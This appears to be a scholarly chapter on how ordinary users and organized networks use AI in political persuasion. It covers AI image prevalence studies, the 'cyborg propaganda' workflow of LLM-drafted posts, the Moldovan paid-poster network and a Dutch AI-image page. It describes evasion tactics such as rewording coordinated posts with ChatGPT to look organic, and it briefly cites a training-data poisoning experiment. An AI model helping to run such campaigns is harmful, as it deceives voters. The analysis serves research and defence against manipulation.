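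Voting raises the same puzzle as protest. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, took up the conclusion of earlier theorists that voting usually costs more than a voter can expect to get back. They added a private benefit, D, which stood for a citizen's sense of duty. The same move turns Bennett and Segerberg's reply to Olson into an inequality. The illustration that follows is not in their work, and its numbers are arbitrary. A person contributes if

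b × dp + e > c

where b is the value to that person of winning, dp is the change in the probability of winning that the contribution brings about, e is the reward of expression and c is the effort.

Let b = 100 and dp = 0.0001, so that one more contribution raises the chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point. Then b × dp is 0.01. Without a reward for expression, even an effort of 0.1 is too much, which is Olson's result. With a reward of e = 0.5, the left side is 0.51. This person still would not contribute if it took an effort of 2, perhaps an evening spent writing and recording a song, but would if it took an effort of 0.1, perhaps a few minutes with a music generator.

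AI therefore lowers c and draws in a different kind of contributor. If b and dp are the same for everyone, an effort of 2 selects people whose e is above 1.99, while an effort of 0.1 admits anyone whose e is above 0.09. Most of the newcomers care much less about expressing themselves. A thousand songs about the minister used to be evidence that a thousand people were quite angry, but if the songs are made with AI, those people may have been only mildly amused. Politicians who judge public feeling by the volume of content would then overestimate how strongly people feel, even though no one set out to deceive them.

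AI may also lower e, because people may get less out of sending a message that a machine wrote. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner et al., 2023) found in two studies that people did not see themselves as owners or authors of AI-generated text, but tended not to declare publicly that AI had written it. The samples were small, at 30 and 96 people, and the models are now old. e has at least two parts, the satisfaction of having said something and the recognition from others. Not feeling like the author reduces the satisfaction, but the recognition can survive as long as the audience doesn't know about the AI.

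Judging by these numbers, the fall in effort usually outweighs the fall in e. With c at 0.1, e can drop from 0.5 to 0.09 before the person gives up. Someone who finds AI-made posts unsatisfying can also still write by hand. A handwritten sign that takes an effort of, say, 0.3 remains worthwhile for a person with an e of 0.5. AI discourages that person only if it also lowers e for the handwritten sign, for instance because viewers start to assume that every moving story is fake. If suspicion cut e to 0.2, the sign would no longer be worth making. Casual contributors would then multiply while some of the sincere ones dropped out.

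An old objection applies to all of this. If e is whatever makes people post, then everyone who posts must have had a high enough e, and the inequality explains nothing. Ordeshook (2006), commenting on the 1968 article, recalled that critics had said the same of D, that it made voters rational by definition. He replied that nobody calls it a tautology to say that people go into restaurants because they are hungry. That is a fair reply, but hunger can be checked independently of restaurant visits. To check e independently of posting, researchers would have to change it on purpose, for example by hiding likes and replies from some users and seeing whether those users make fewer political posts.

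### From protest to AI-made content

Bennett and Segerberg's cases are protests in which people mostly showed their own faces and spoke about their own lives. The teenager's sign was testimony, so a reader who trusted it learned about one person's medical bills. Anyone can now make a picture of a teenager with diabetes who doesn't exist, perhaps out of sympathy for real ones. Such a picture fits the 99% frame just as well and could spread just as far, but it is not evidence of anything. The theory can explain why somebody would share it, though it is of little use for modeling the harm.

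None of the terms in the inequality depends directly on whether a post is true. A person can enjoy sharing a false story as much as a true one, and truth mainly affects the risk to their reputation, which belongs in c. *Participatory propaganda and the intentional (re)production of disinformation around international conflict* (Chernobrov, 2025) cites surveys in several countries in which 17% to 29% of social media users had shared news that they believed to be false at the time. Researchers have found motives such as helping one's own side, getting a reaction and having fun, which could equally lead someone to share a true story.

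The theory also gives a reason to doubt that content that is easy to produce leads to mass persuasion. Bennett and Segerberg warned that personal action frames do not spread by themselves, because people have to show one another how to adopt a theme and make it their own. Occupy's slogan had a visible format that anyone could copy: a face, a sheet of paper and a story. Making a thousand variations of a slogan does not make anyone want to share one, just as Rybar's batch of tweets did not attract readers to its smaller accounts. AI might help with imitation, though, because prompts are easy to copy. Someone who likes a friend's cartoon of a politician can ask for the same cartoon with a different joke.

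Bennett and Segerberg measured success largely by media coverage and changes in public debate. Cao's other main criticism is that a crowd without formal organization probably can't win anything more material, given that Occupy failed to get its concerns onto the policy agenda. This is a serious weakness for a protest movement but less of one for persuasion, since a crowd that changes how a country talks about inequality has persuaded some people. But evidence that a crowd changed public debate does not show that it changed votes, which are the concern of a defender who fears that AI-made posts will swing an election.

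### Participatory propaganda and disinformation

Another body of research examines how ordinary people come to take part in deception. *The Audience is the Amplifier* (Wanless and Berk, 2019) describes participatory propaganda, in which a propagandist uses personal data to tailor provocative messages and pushes them into online communities that are likely to agree. Members of those communities add to the messages and spread them, unintentionally furthering the propagandist's aims. The audience thus does part of the work that a centralized operation would otherwise have to pay for. Wanless and Berk identified the pattern in the 2016 US presidential election and later found it in the UK and Canada. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson) likewise treats influence operations as work that goes on within online crowds.

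Participatory disinformation refers to false or misleading claims that elites and crowds build together. In November 2020, voters in Arizona complained that the felt-tip pens at their polling places bled through the ballots. The ink did bleed through, but this rarely caused a ballot to be rejected, and officials counted the rejected ones by other means. President Trump had spent months telling supporters to expect fraud, and his campaign had asked them to collect evidence of it. One worried Arizona voter with few followers posted about the pens, drew almost 9,000 retweets, and deleted the post hours later after reading a correction. A conservative operative and two of Trump's sons nevertheless helped spread the claim to a far larger audience.

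Kate Starbird, who studied these rumors with colleagues, compares such campaigns to improvised theater, in which performers share a premise and a few rules but have no script. In 2020 politicians supplied the premise that the election was rigged, followers offered material that seemed to fit, and prominent people picked the best of it. The comparison helps to explain why corrections achieve so little. During the 2024 campaign JD Vance repeated a claim about immigrants while conceding that it might "turn out to be false". Prochaska, Duskin and colleagues argue in *Mobilizing Manufactured Reality* that such crowds can also act offline, tracing how participatory disinformation spurred people to action around the 2020 election. So the theory's origin in the study of protest doesn't rule out applying it to false claims.

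In 2020 the improvisers depended on finding something, such as a stained ballot or envelopes in a dumpster. A supporter with an image generator can now make a picture of a stained ballot instead. That probably would not have made much difference in Arizona, where the claim spread well through photographs and videos of real events that people had misunderstood.

Some participants knowingly share falsehoods. Chernobrov interviewed more than 100 Armenians and Azerbaijanis living abroad about their online activism during the 2020 war over Karabakh. Most tried to check what they posted, but many admitted to sharing things they knew or suspected were false. They felt that the cause justified inaccuracies, that they had to win the information war and that the foreign press was biased against them. Some doubted that they had any right to question reports from the front while living so far away. Media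 literacy lessons would not stop people from sharing stories they already know are false.

It can also be hard to tell whether anyone at the top is directing the crowd. *Ambient Propaganda* (Noordenbos and Tuters, 2026) examines seemingly ordinary TikTok users who backed the Kremlin in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It describes them as tuning in to the platform's algorithm and to an aggressive mood already present in Russian politics. Users who repeat a government's line after picking it up from the mood around them are engaged in crowd-sourced persuasion, because the government benefits even though no one assigned the message.

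Elites don't have to be politicians. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of the Big Lie* relates the idea of participatory disinformation to GamerGate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. In Karabakh, diaspora activist groups produced some of the images that individuals then shared.

This research weakens the claim that a crowd has no center to remove. Nobody could have stopped the Arizona voters from noticing their pens, but a fairly small number of large accounts turned their complaints into a national story, and a platform can identify those accounts. It is less clear how much the platform gains by acting against them. A week after the 2020 election, an aspiring influencer claimed that someone had stolen her mother's vote in Michigan and urged followers to check for votes cast under their maiden names. About 70% of the tweets about the theory were retweets, quotes or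 mentions of her account. Twitter suspended the account within about a day, and the theory faded. Within a few days, supporters of the same movement were developing other theories that the election had been stolen.

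## What ordinary users made with AI in recent elections

If AI lets casual contributors make political content in minutes, that content should turn up in large samples of ordinary posts. Two research teams looked for it in posts from the 2024 US presidential campaign, one on X and the other on Instagram.

### How much AI content people posted

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) analyzed 24.7 million election posts from July to September 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify nearly 2.5 million images as AI-generated or not. GPT-4o gave a usable answer for about 90% of the images and labeled 12.33% of those AI-generated. About 88,000 accounts, or 23% of those that posted any image, posted at least one image labeled AI-generated.

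GPT-4o makes mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when most of the images are real. On a test set of 2,400 images, half of them AI-made, it scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines how many AI images a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. Suppose this means that it gets 4% wrong in each direction. If t is the true share of AI images on X, the share it flags is

0.96t + 0.04(1 − t)

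Setting this equal to 0.1233 gives t of about 9%. The true figure could also be higher, because the real pictures in the test came from a general web collection, and GPT-4o may do better or worse on campaign graphics. The team's figure for text, 1.37% of posts, is less reliable. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.4% of human-written posts would produce it even if nobody had used AI.

In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues studied 239,526 Instagram images posted between April and August 2024. An OpenAI detection tool labeled about 5% of them as AI-generated. A language model judged which were memes, meaning images that people humorously adapt and pass on. When two assistants checked 500 images by hand, the automatic labels were right 85% to 92% of the time. About 10% of the images were memes, and 15% of those were AI-generated, so most of the AI images were not memes. The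 gap between 5% on Instagram and 12% on X may not reflect a real difference between the platforms, since the teams used different detectors and covered different months.

Chang and colleagues also measured what drew likes and comments. Their model can be written as

log(likes) = a + b × followers + c × M + d × A + g × (M × A)

where M is 1 for a meme and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 for an AI-generated image and 0 otherwise. Followers mattered most. The meme format raised engagement (c was positive), while AI generation on its own lowered it (d was negative). The last term, g, was positive, so AI did better inside a meme than outside one. That alone doesn't prove that AI memes beat handmade ones. For two accounts with equally many followers, the difference between an AI meme and a handmade meme is d + g, which is above zero only if g outweighs the penalty in d. Chang and colleagues describe the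 net result as a slight boost.

The study attributes the pattern to people choosing among the generated pictures and attaching one to a joke that others recognize. One example shows Joe Biden's head on a cyborg, with a caption about preparing him for the debate. The meme relied on an image generator and on viewers who had been hearing about Biden's age for months. The study can't rule out that accounts with more engaged audiences simply use AI memes more often.

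The use of AI images also differed by party. They made up 16% of posts supporting Democrats and 14% of posts attacking Republicans, compared with 11% of posts supporting Republicans and 15.5% of posts attacking Democrats. The two-point gap between supportive and attacking posts on the Democratic side is small given the labels' error rate, but the 4.5-point gap on the Republican side is more convincing.

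Counts for 2026 are easier to find for candidates than for voters, because television airtime leaves a financial record and using a free image generator at home does not. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly $80 million has been spent airing AI-made television advertisements in the 2026 US cycle. The paper's own data cover the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 US candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose over that period, and challengers' campaigns produced more of it than incumbents' did. This rise is in centralized persuasion, since the campaigns are organizations using AI in their own names.

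### Four kinds of AI portrayal

Daepp and colleagues used their interviews in Taiwan and India to classify AI-generated content by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal promoted a candidate or attacked one. These categories separate cartoons from forgeries, which a percentage of AI-generated content doesn't do. A label or watermark can make AI use obvious, but more often the style does, as when a politician appears as a cartoon.

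| | Obvious AI use | Hidden AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes", such as images of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, with religious iconography | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorized, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders' faces on Bollywood actors lamenting their failures | "Deepfakes", such as a US congressman's speech with altered words |

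Only the bottom right cell matches what most defenders had prepared for. Taiwanese fact-checkers had trained the public to spot deceptive fakes, and Indian fact-checkers and media outlets had formed coalitions with special units to track and analyze them. Defenders in both places saw fairly few deceptive fakes. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, told the researchers that people in India were using AI for voter outreach and political memes.

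The Indian creators had practical reasons to make AI use obvious. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI media company, described how a deepfake of a Bollywood actress made the news and Modi then spoke against deepfakes. Jadoun stopped making such content for a time and thought the business was finished. Later, Jadoun and other technologists published a transparency pledge, and Jadoun began putting a visible watermark on the company's work. In India, a misleading portrayal can lead to a defamation charge, and an obvious cartoon carries less risk. One influencer said an arrest had made them more careful about facts.

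Reputation had a similar effect. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, said that the industry is small and that anyone caught doing something shady would lose work. His page had become an asset, and a successful deception would have risked it for a quick profit.

These interviews are better evidence about professionals than about the general public. Daepp and colleagues spoke to no creators in Taiwan, and in India they mostly met consultants, advertisers and influencers, who have more to lose than a student with 200 followers. The interviews suggest that being identifiable restrains people. Indian fact-checkers saw use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs fall when it introduced a fee of about a dollar a month. The fee was trivial, but it tied each user to a payment account. Amateurs are also more constrained by the limits built into commercial tools.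 AI images that circulated during a recent border conflict in India showed cartoon blood at most, which is consistent with the image generators' rules against violent content.

However, identifiable people don't always disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that US campaigns that frequently used AI often didn't say so. Some of this undisclosed use may be routine writing help that nobody would think to announce. Indian influencers may also fear police complaints more than American candidates do.

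The risk of making a joke can depend on its target. Indian influencers superimposed Modi on a video of a dancing rapper, a soft fake in the taxonomy. When a dancing video of Modi spread in May 2024, he publicly said he enjoyed watching it. Indian media reported that police in Kolkata had meanwhile threatened legal action against a user over a similar video of Mamata Banerjee, then chief minister of West Bengal. Both clips were obvious fakes. A creator reading the news that week would have learned that an AI label offers little protection if the authorities dislike a video, and that praising the powerful is safer than mocking them. Fear of the law can therefore suppress satire as well as deception.

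### Trump's invented supporters

AI use that is obvious in an original post can also become hidden when others repost the image. In March 2024, the BBC's *Trump supporters target black voters with faked AI images* reported on dozens of fake pictures of Black people with Donald Trump or supporting him. One, first posted by a satirical account that generates pictures of Trump, showed him posing with Black men on a front porch. It became popular only after somebody reposted it with the false caption that Trump had stopped his motorcade to meet the men. One of the people who spread it, a committed Trump supporter in Michigan who posted as "Shaggy", got over 1.3 million views.

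Both posts used the same picture, but it moved from the taxonomy's "obvious" category to its "hidden" one. The satirist's intentions could not prevent this, though a visible watermark might have if the reposter had left it in place.

Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host in Florida, and his team made another of the pictures, which showed Trump with his arms around a group of Black women at a party. Kaye attached it to an article about Black voters who supported Trump and posted it on Facebook to more than a million followers, some of whom appeared to believe it was real. "I'm not claiming it is accurate," Kaye told the BBC, adding that anyone who voted because of one photo had only themselves to blame. One would expect this attitude from the theory of connective action, since the reward for sharing a story does not depend on whether it is true.

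The BBC found no evidence directly linking the pictures to the Trump campaign, and Fortune (2024) also reported that they had not been linked to it. That makes them the best-documented American example of supporters deceiving voters on their own initiative. However, Kaye is not a typical ordinary user, with a radio show, a staff and a larger audience than many newspapers have.

In other cases nobody knows who made the image. After Hurricane Helene in the autumn of 2024, a picture of a crying child holding a puppy in a boat spread on X, where some posts got millions of views. OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) reported that many Republicans eager to criticize the Biden administration's disaster response had reacted emotionally to it, while others quickly pointed out signs of AI such as malformed limbs. People kept sharing the picture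 even after its origin was questioned. Many people evidently spread it, but a single person may have made it, and that person's motive can't be determined from the picture.

### Fan videos in Germany

Ordinary users also took part in the campaign for Germany's February 2025 federal election, though mostly with little use of AI. *TikTok Edits, Vibes, Audio Memes* (Bösch, 2026) analyzed 1,207 TikTok videos from official party and candidate accounts. It also covered a sample of fan accounts, 3,230 fan-made "edits" (clips of politicians cut to music), and ten sounds that supporters reused.

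TikTok lets anyone reuse the sound from a video in a new one. In one clip, Jan van Aken, a leading candidate of the left-wing party Die Linke, angrily told an imagined father that his daughter had reason to fear groups of men, whether they were migrants or not. In two weeks, people used the sound in 3,292 videos, mostly of young women miming the words or dancing. The local party account that posted the original had 14,000 likes, while five of the most prominent copies had more than 1.2 million combined.

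Every copy used van Aken's words, but women performed them as a comment on their own lives without being told to, often with captions such as "exactly what he said". In connective action theory, Die Linke had accidentally supplied a personal action frame.

The clearest use of AI was a techno song shared by supporters of the AfD, a far-right German party. In it, a deep male voice, probably synthetic, repeats that Germany needs the AfD. By the end of the campaign the song had appeared in over 9,000 videos. Some showed people miming to it, while others came from anonymous accounts and contained AI-made material such as dancing smurfs. Official AfD accounts rarely used it. Bösch could not trace the song's creator, and it had appeared under several artists' names on music services. AI may therefore have been needed only to make the song, which thousands of people and an unknown number of fake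 accounts then used in videos that did not require AI.

The AfD also had by far the largest network of supporter accounts on TikTok, with 12,790 fan accounts by one count, against 873 for the Social Democrats, the next highest. Kinast and Marquart's *#bundestagswahl*, which collected nearly 48,000 TikTok posts about the election, likewise found that the AfD dominated the party hashtags throughout the campaign.

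It is less clear whether that network counts as a crowd. On January 8, Alice Weidel, the AfD's lead candidate, posted a video asking supporters to download campaign material, publish it on their own channels and send in the link. Three senders a week would win a signed T-shirt. *Swipe, Like, Vote* (Bösch and Geusen, 2025) compares this with a Telegram group from the 2024 European election campaign that offered a chance to win an iPhone for posting an AfD candidate's videos. It calls the supporter network "partly orchestrated", but also cites an analysis that attributes the party's strength to decentralized production by enthusiasts.

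Supporters also created messages that candidates and parties later used. An unofficial account called "robrat" posted edits that made the Green candidate Robert Habeck look cool and attractive, and Habeck later reposted fan videos with the same slogans. The Christian Democrats' official accounts adopted the style of a fan edit about the young Friedrich Merz.

### What would show that a crowd was behind it

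A defender who finds 9,000 videos with the same song needs a way to tell whether a crowd made them. The obvious signs of a crowd are many authors, no common instruction and varied messages, but each is harder to use than it looks.

It is hard to count the people making AI election content because researchers see only accounts. One operator can run many accounts, so the number of accounts is an upper limit on the number of people. The number of posts is a worse measure, since one person may post all day. Bösch separated authentic from inauthentic accounts by signs such as profile pictures, identifiable names and a consistent posting history, but presented the division only as a practical aid. An operator who knows these signs can imitate most of them.

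Investigators can look for signs that someone instructed users to post, such as appeals like Weidel's, prizes, payments, and identical files appearing at the same time, but they can't prove that no one gave instructions. An appeal also doesn't show that every account was responding to it. Someone who had been making Weidel edits for a year before the T-shirt offer was not recruited by it. Comparing an account's posts before and after the appeal, and its own material with the files the party supplied, would help show whether the appeal influenced it.

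Varied wording is no longer good evidence that people are writing for themselves, because AI can rewrite one message a thousand times. Indian operators already use AI to reword messages so that they don't look sponsored. Daepp and colleagues call such posts "AIPasta" and cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake them for a real consensus than posts that repeated the same text. Timing isn't much help either. Chang and colleagues found that AI memes and ordinary memes peaked around the same events, including Trump's conviction and the attempt to assassinate him, as one would expect if people were reacting to the news. But the flurry of AI posts after Taiwan's mistaken missile alert also followed the news.

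Content that no campaign would want is better evidence of a real crowd. For several years, German TikTok users have made edits that imagine a romance between Weidel and Sahra Wagenknecht, a politician from the far left. The videos had 61.4 million views by the end of 2022, and it is hard to see which party would have paid for them. A real crowd makes different factual mistakes, shares private jokes and embarrasses its own side. An operator could fake this too, but would have to put effort into posts that don't help the client. Thousands of differently worded posts that never stray from the point should arouse more suspicion than a collection full of contradictions.

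### When a few accounts get most of the views

On X, about 10% of the accounts that posted AI images accounted for 80% of those images, and about 3% of the accounts that posted AI text accounted for 80% of that text. To find the most influential accounts, Chen and colleagues scored each one by the largest number h such that it had posted at least h AI items, each reposted at least h times. An account with five AI images, each reposted at least five times, scores 5, while an account with only one AI image scores at most 1, however often it is reposted.

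For images, the top 1% on this measure was 128 accounts, of which 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. About 83% of the 128 paid for X Premium, which gives their replies priority. As a group, they scored higher than other accounts on a test for automated behavior, and their scores clustered in two ranges, one typical of people and the other typical of bots. The test worked only for accounts created before May 2023, and Chen and colleagues did not investigate whether any of the 128 were working together.

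Concentration alone doesn't show that there is a hidden organizer, because attention on social media is always uneven. Bösch and Geusen report that the seven German lead candidates' 623 TikTok campaign videos got 19.1 million likes in total, while a single nine-second video of a sunset near Mecca by the entertainer Younes Zarou got 22.7 million. The sharing of AI images also isn't unusually concentrated. In the 2016 US election, 0.1% of Twitter users accounted for nearly 80% of the fake news shared there, whereas ten percent of the AI image posters on X is about 8,800 accounts.

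Political scientists have a way of counting parties that allows for differences in size, and it works for accounts too. The effective number of voices is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

where each s is one account's share of all views. Take an invented case in which ten accounts get 8% of the views each and a thousand small accounts divide the remaining 20%. N is about 16. So 1,010 people made something, but the audience heard roughly what it would have heard from 16 equally loud people. Now suppose that one person secretly runs the ten large accounts. That person's share is 80%, and N falls to about 1.6.

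In the first version, the content is still crowd-sourced, because each of the ten chose a message without being told to, as Kaye did with the party picture. In the second, it is centralized persuasion alongside a thousand uninvolved users. Both have the same distribution of views across accounts, so no measure of concentration could tell them apart. Investigators would need evidence that the ten accounts share an operator or take instructions. If the accounts are independent, a platform could still prevent most of the exposure by acting against only ten people, but each of them could fairly say they had only been expressing an opinion.

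## Campaigns that direct real people's accounts

People can post sincerely under their own names while following an organizer's instructions, which lets a campaign spread a centralized message through a crowd's accounts. Put People First gave its supporters only a theme, but the organizers described here also supply the message, sometimes word for word.

### Identity and articulation

In *Puppets or partners?*, Jonas Kunst and co-authors classify online influence by identity and articulation. Identity is whether the account belongs to the person it seems to belong to. Articulation is whether that person wrote the message or a central source generated it.

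| | Fake identity | Real identity |
|---|---|---|
| Centrally generated message | Botnet: automated accounts post from scripts | Cyborg propaganda: real people post what a central system wrote for them |
| Self-written message | Troll farm: staff write by hand while posing as other people | Grassroots action: citizens post their own views |

Researchers had already used "cyborg" for accounts that behave sometimes like a bot and sometimes like a person. Many of these accounts belong to activists and public figures who automate some of their own posting. In cyborg propaganda, users don't have to automate anything, because the automation happens before the message reaches them.

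The matrix separates cases by who produced the words, but a defender looking for a center to act against also has to ask who chose the message. Troll farms therefore don't fit their cell well. The staff write their own sentences, but an employer decides what those sentences argue, so a troll farm is as centralized as a botnet. The student who makes a poster with an image generator doesn't fit well either, because a machine produced the picture but nobody told the student to make it. Kunst and co-authors partly allow for this by requiring a coordinating hub in their definition of cyborg propaganda, which excludes the student.

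### From directive to post

The process begins with a directive, such as "Oppose the new tax bill". An organizer may come up with it or base it on a topic that monitoring software has flagged. Kunst and co-authors also describe an "autopilot" mode in which AI finds a divisive issue and drafts the directive with little human help.

A language model then turns the directive into a different draft for each supporter, based on their background and past posts. A shopkeeper might get a paragraph about small firms' margins, and a nurse might get a joke about payday. Each supporter approves or edits the draft on their phone and posts it from their own account. The organizer may reward them with points or money. Software tracks how people react, and the organizer uses the results to choose the next directive and improve the next drafts.

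Campaigns that direct real people's accounts avoid two obstacles that hold back ordinary influence operations. Supporters who read drafts before posting them provide free checking, which made up most of the cost in Musser's estimate, and they already have friends and relatives who follow and trust them. But the organizer has to find these supporters, which Kunst and co-authors expect to be the main bottleneck. They warn that this gives organizers a reason to ask users for the political leanings of their friends and neighbors, which the organizer could match with voter registers.

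Campaigns vary the wording of posts to hide their coordination, but this may not work for long. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that posted thousands of tweets about a Rwandan election. There are only so many ways to phrase a short text on a fixed theme, so the more versions a campaign generates, the more likely they are to show a "family resemblance". Matching each supporter's own style might delay this, but every draft still has to make the organizer's point.

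Posts can also end up in the data used to train later AI models. Kunst and co-authors fear that a long campaign could bias those models. They cite an experiment in which a model gave harmful answers after researchers replaced as little as 0.001% of its medical training data with misinformation. It's unclear how far that result applies to politics, where the training data would also include the other side's posts.

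### What vendors advertise and what people have used

Several tools carry out some or all of these steps, but the evidence about them varies in quality. Kunst and co-authors treat companies' promotional material as evidence of a tool's supposed abilities, not of how anyone has used it.

| Tool | What it offers | What others have documented |
|---|---|---|
| Act.IL | Organized amplification of political messages by civilians | Real use until 2022; researchers analyzed it in 2019, before current AI tools |
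| Greenfly | To "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message" | Only the company's marketing, as far as the paper shows |
| LogiVote | Unique AI-written comments for users to post from their own accounts | Clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal |
| Impact | AI-written replies that supporters copy and paste | A prototype with eight downloads in October 2024 |

LogiVote is the strongest evidence that campaigns are buying the whole workflow, but its client list doesn't show how many people posted the comments. The reporting on LogiVote comes from Rory White of Canada's National Observer, who co-wrote the paper, so the paper doesn't independently confirm it. The paper's other main example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the paper, GoLaxy's leaked documents cover data collection, psychological profiles and content generation. They are evidence for the early steps of the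 workflow but not for the step in which real citizens approve posts.

Impact had almost no users, but its demonstration videos show how such a tool works. 404 Media's *AI-Powered Social Media Manipulation App Promises to 'Shape Reality'* describes a video in which a developer named Thielen directs supporters to a tweet about the International Court of Justice, which had issued an opinion that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territories was illegal. Thielen typed in talking points and a target audience, and the app gave each supporter a "seed" that set the tone, length and angle of the reply. One supporter's seed specified frustration and capital letters, and another's specified a short, meme-like reply with a trending hashtag. Both drafts included the complaint that the court had said nothing about Hamas. OpenAI noticed a similar resemblance among the Rwandan tweets.

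The tweet was accurate. When 404 Media asked why the demonstration sent people to undermine it, Thielen replied, "That was just me being lazy", and explained that he had clicked on the top search result without looking at it. The process didn't require anyone to find an error first. Shapiro, the other developer, said that coordinated groups can help or harass, and saw no problem as long as they did "good, truthful things", but the software can't ensure that they do.

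### Paid posters in Moldova

The fullest record of a directed network of real people comes from Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, because reporters from two newsrooms got inside the network. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army* (2025) follows one reporter from an invitation to "free training on social networks" in November 2024 to her removal from the group the following March. *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* (Marocico and Mirodan, 2025) describes what a BBC reporter saw closer to the vote. Both investigations linked the network to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch in Moscow.

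Russian-speaking managers, known as curators, trained recruits through the messaging app Telegram and then assigned them topics. One curator recommended using ChatGPT to reword texts so that posts would not be identical. The BBC's reporter and her fellow recruits also learned to make posts with ChatGPT, but trainers warned that too much AI would stop the posts from feeling "organic". Recruits sent links to their posts to a Telegram bot, which curators used to check compliance and calculate pay.

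DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) traced 253 accounts with 28,708 posts and over 55 million views, or about 1,900 views per post and 23 for each of Moldova's 2.4 million people. But one person can watch many videos, some viewers may have lived abroad, and the curators had told recruits to like and share one another's posts. The figures show that the network reached well beyond its own members, but not how many voters saw its posts.

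The Moldovan network was closer to a troll farm whose staff worked from home than to cyborg propaganda, although real people posted centrally chosen messages that AI had helped to vary. Its curators encouraged recruits to open "work accounts" under pseudonyms and to add personal posts that would make them look genuine. One curator, who went by Adam, advised each recruit to have three accounts they wouldn't mind losing, and said the project would have to become an "internet bot farm" that looked like several unconnected people. ChatGPT made the rewording easier, but recruits could have done it by hand, and the reporting doesn't describe software that generated a draft for each user.

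The recruits could change the wording but not the message. In January 2025, the curators told them to post that Chișinău, the capital, was on the brink of bankruptcy under its mayor, Ion Ceban. When some recruits objected, Adam answered that this was not "an enthusiasts' club" and that anyone who disliked the work should leave the training.

The evidence of payment is good but incomplete. Adam told recruits that the money came "directly from Moscow", and the BBC filmed a coordinator on the phone asking for money from Moscow to pay salaries. The coordinator had promised the BBC's reporter 3,000 lei (about $170) a month. Ziarul de Gardă's reporter never got paid because the curators removed her from the group after she supplied her bank details.

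### The Dutch page run by two legislators

Two politicians secretly ran a Dutch Facebook page called "We're not filing charges against Geert Wilders." The page supported Wilders's far-right Freedom Party (PVV) and published AI-made pictures of its opponents. Several showed Frans Timmermans, who led the rival GroenLinks-PvdA alliance. Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) mentions one of him stealing from white people's bags to give to refugees, and reports that the pictures often drew threats, including death threats. According to EUobserver, the page got 74 million views between June and October 2025.

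Two days before the October 29 election, the newspaper de Volkskrant identified the page's administrators as Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, both sitting PVV members of parliament. The magazine De Groene Amsterdammer had linked the two men to the page eleven days earlier. Timmermans's party filed a police report (Dutch News, *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats*, 2025), and Wilders apologized (DutchReview, *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader*).

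Boon had denied it in parliament long before that. The lower house's integrity board, the College van onderzoek integriteit Tweede Kamer (2026), received sixteen complaints about the pictures. It found that in a December 2024 debate, another member asked Boon about a Facebook page full of fake news, and he replied that he was not part of it and would never contribute to it. The board spoke to him twice, but he never answered its questions on the substance.

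The page was an influence operation that drew in real followers. It was not cyborg propaganda because, as far as these accounts show, nobody told the followers to share the pictures or threaten Timmermans. If an ordinary fan had run the page, the same pictures and threats would have been crowd-sourced persuasion. The operation was centralized because two members of parliament chose the content while readers took it for the work of supporters. That holds even if Wilders's party knew nothing about it, because the two men controlled what the page published.

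Exposure could also have more effect on legislators than on an anonymous fan, because legislators have a reputation, a party leader and an integrity board to worry about. But the threats came from real people who were presumably already angry at Timmermans, and naming the page's owners would not necessarily calm them.

### Organized supporters in Hungary and Ethiopia

Organized supporters are harder to classify when no one has shown who wrote their posts. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, openly organized supporters to campaign for it online. If they wrote their own posts, they were campaigning as party members have long done. The campaign was closer to cyborg propaganda if the party supplied the posts, although the party's role would be much less hidden because it recruited openly.

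WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) documents a different way of suggesting popular support, used in Hungary. Some videos showed AI-generated citizens giving political opinions in the style of street interviews. A TikTok account called BrüsszelÜzem used AI-generated news anchors and experts to comment on the opposition politician Péter Magyar, often alongside real footage taken out of context. AI-generated citizens don't need to be recruited and can't object to assignments, as the Moldovans did, but they also have no friends who would trust their messages.

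Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, contrast Ethiopia, where the state leads organized online support, with Mali, where many domestic and foreign actors compete for influence. The Ethiopian state is better able to mobilize people behind its narratives and foreign policy, and Ethiopians abroad take part too. The Ethiopian case is evidence of organization, not of AI use. The researchers expect operations that combine people and AI to arrive before fully autonomous ones, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility while AI handles translation and variation.

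An Ethiopian living abroad who repeats the government's line out of patriotism may be acting freely. It is harder to say whether a civil servant is acting freely when they post the same sentence for fear of losing their job if they stay silent. Evidence of who wrote the sentence would not settle this. An investigator would need to know what happens to people who refuse to post.

A directed network in such a country could also influence people who never go online, because journalists, teachers and religious leaders are more likely to be connected, and they pass on what they read. Only 36% of people in the UN telecommunication agency's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used news source across 38 African countries surveyed. Listeners would hear that people are angry, without the clues that might have shown who organized the anger.

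### Manipulation or empowerment

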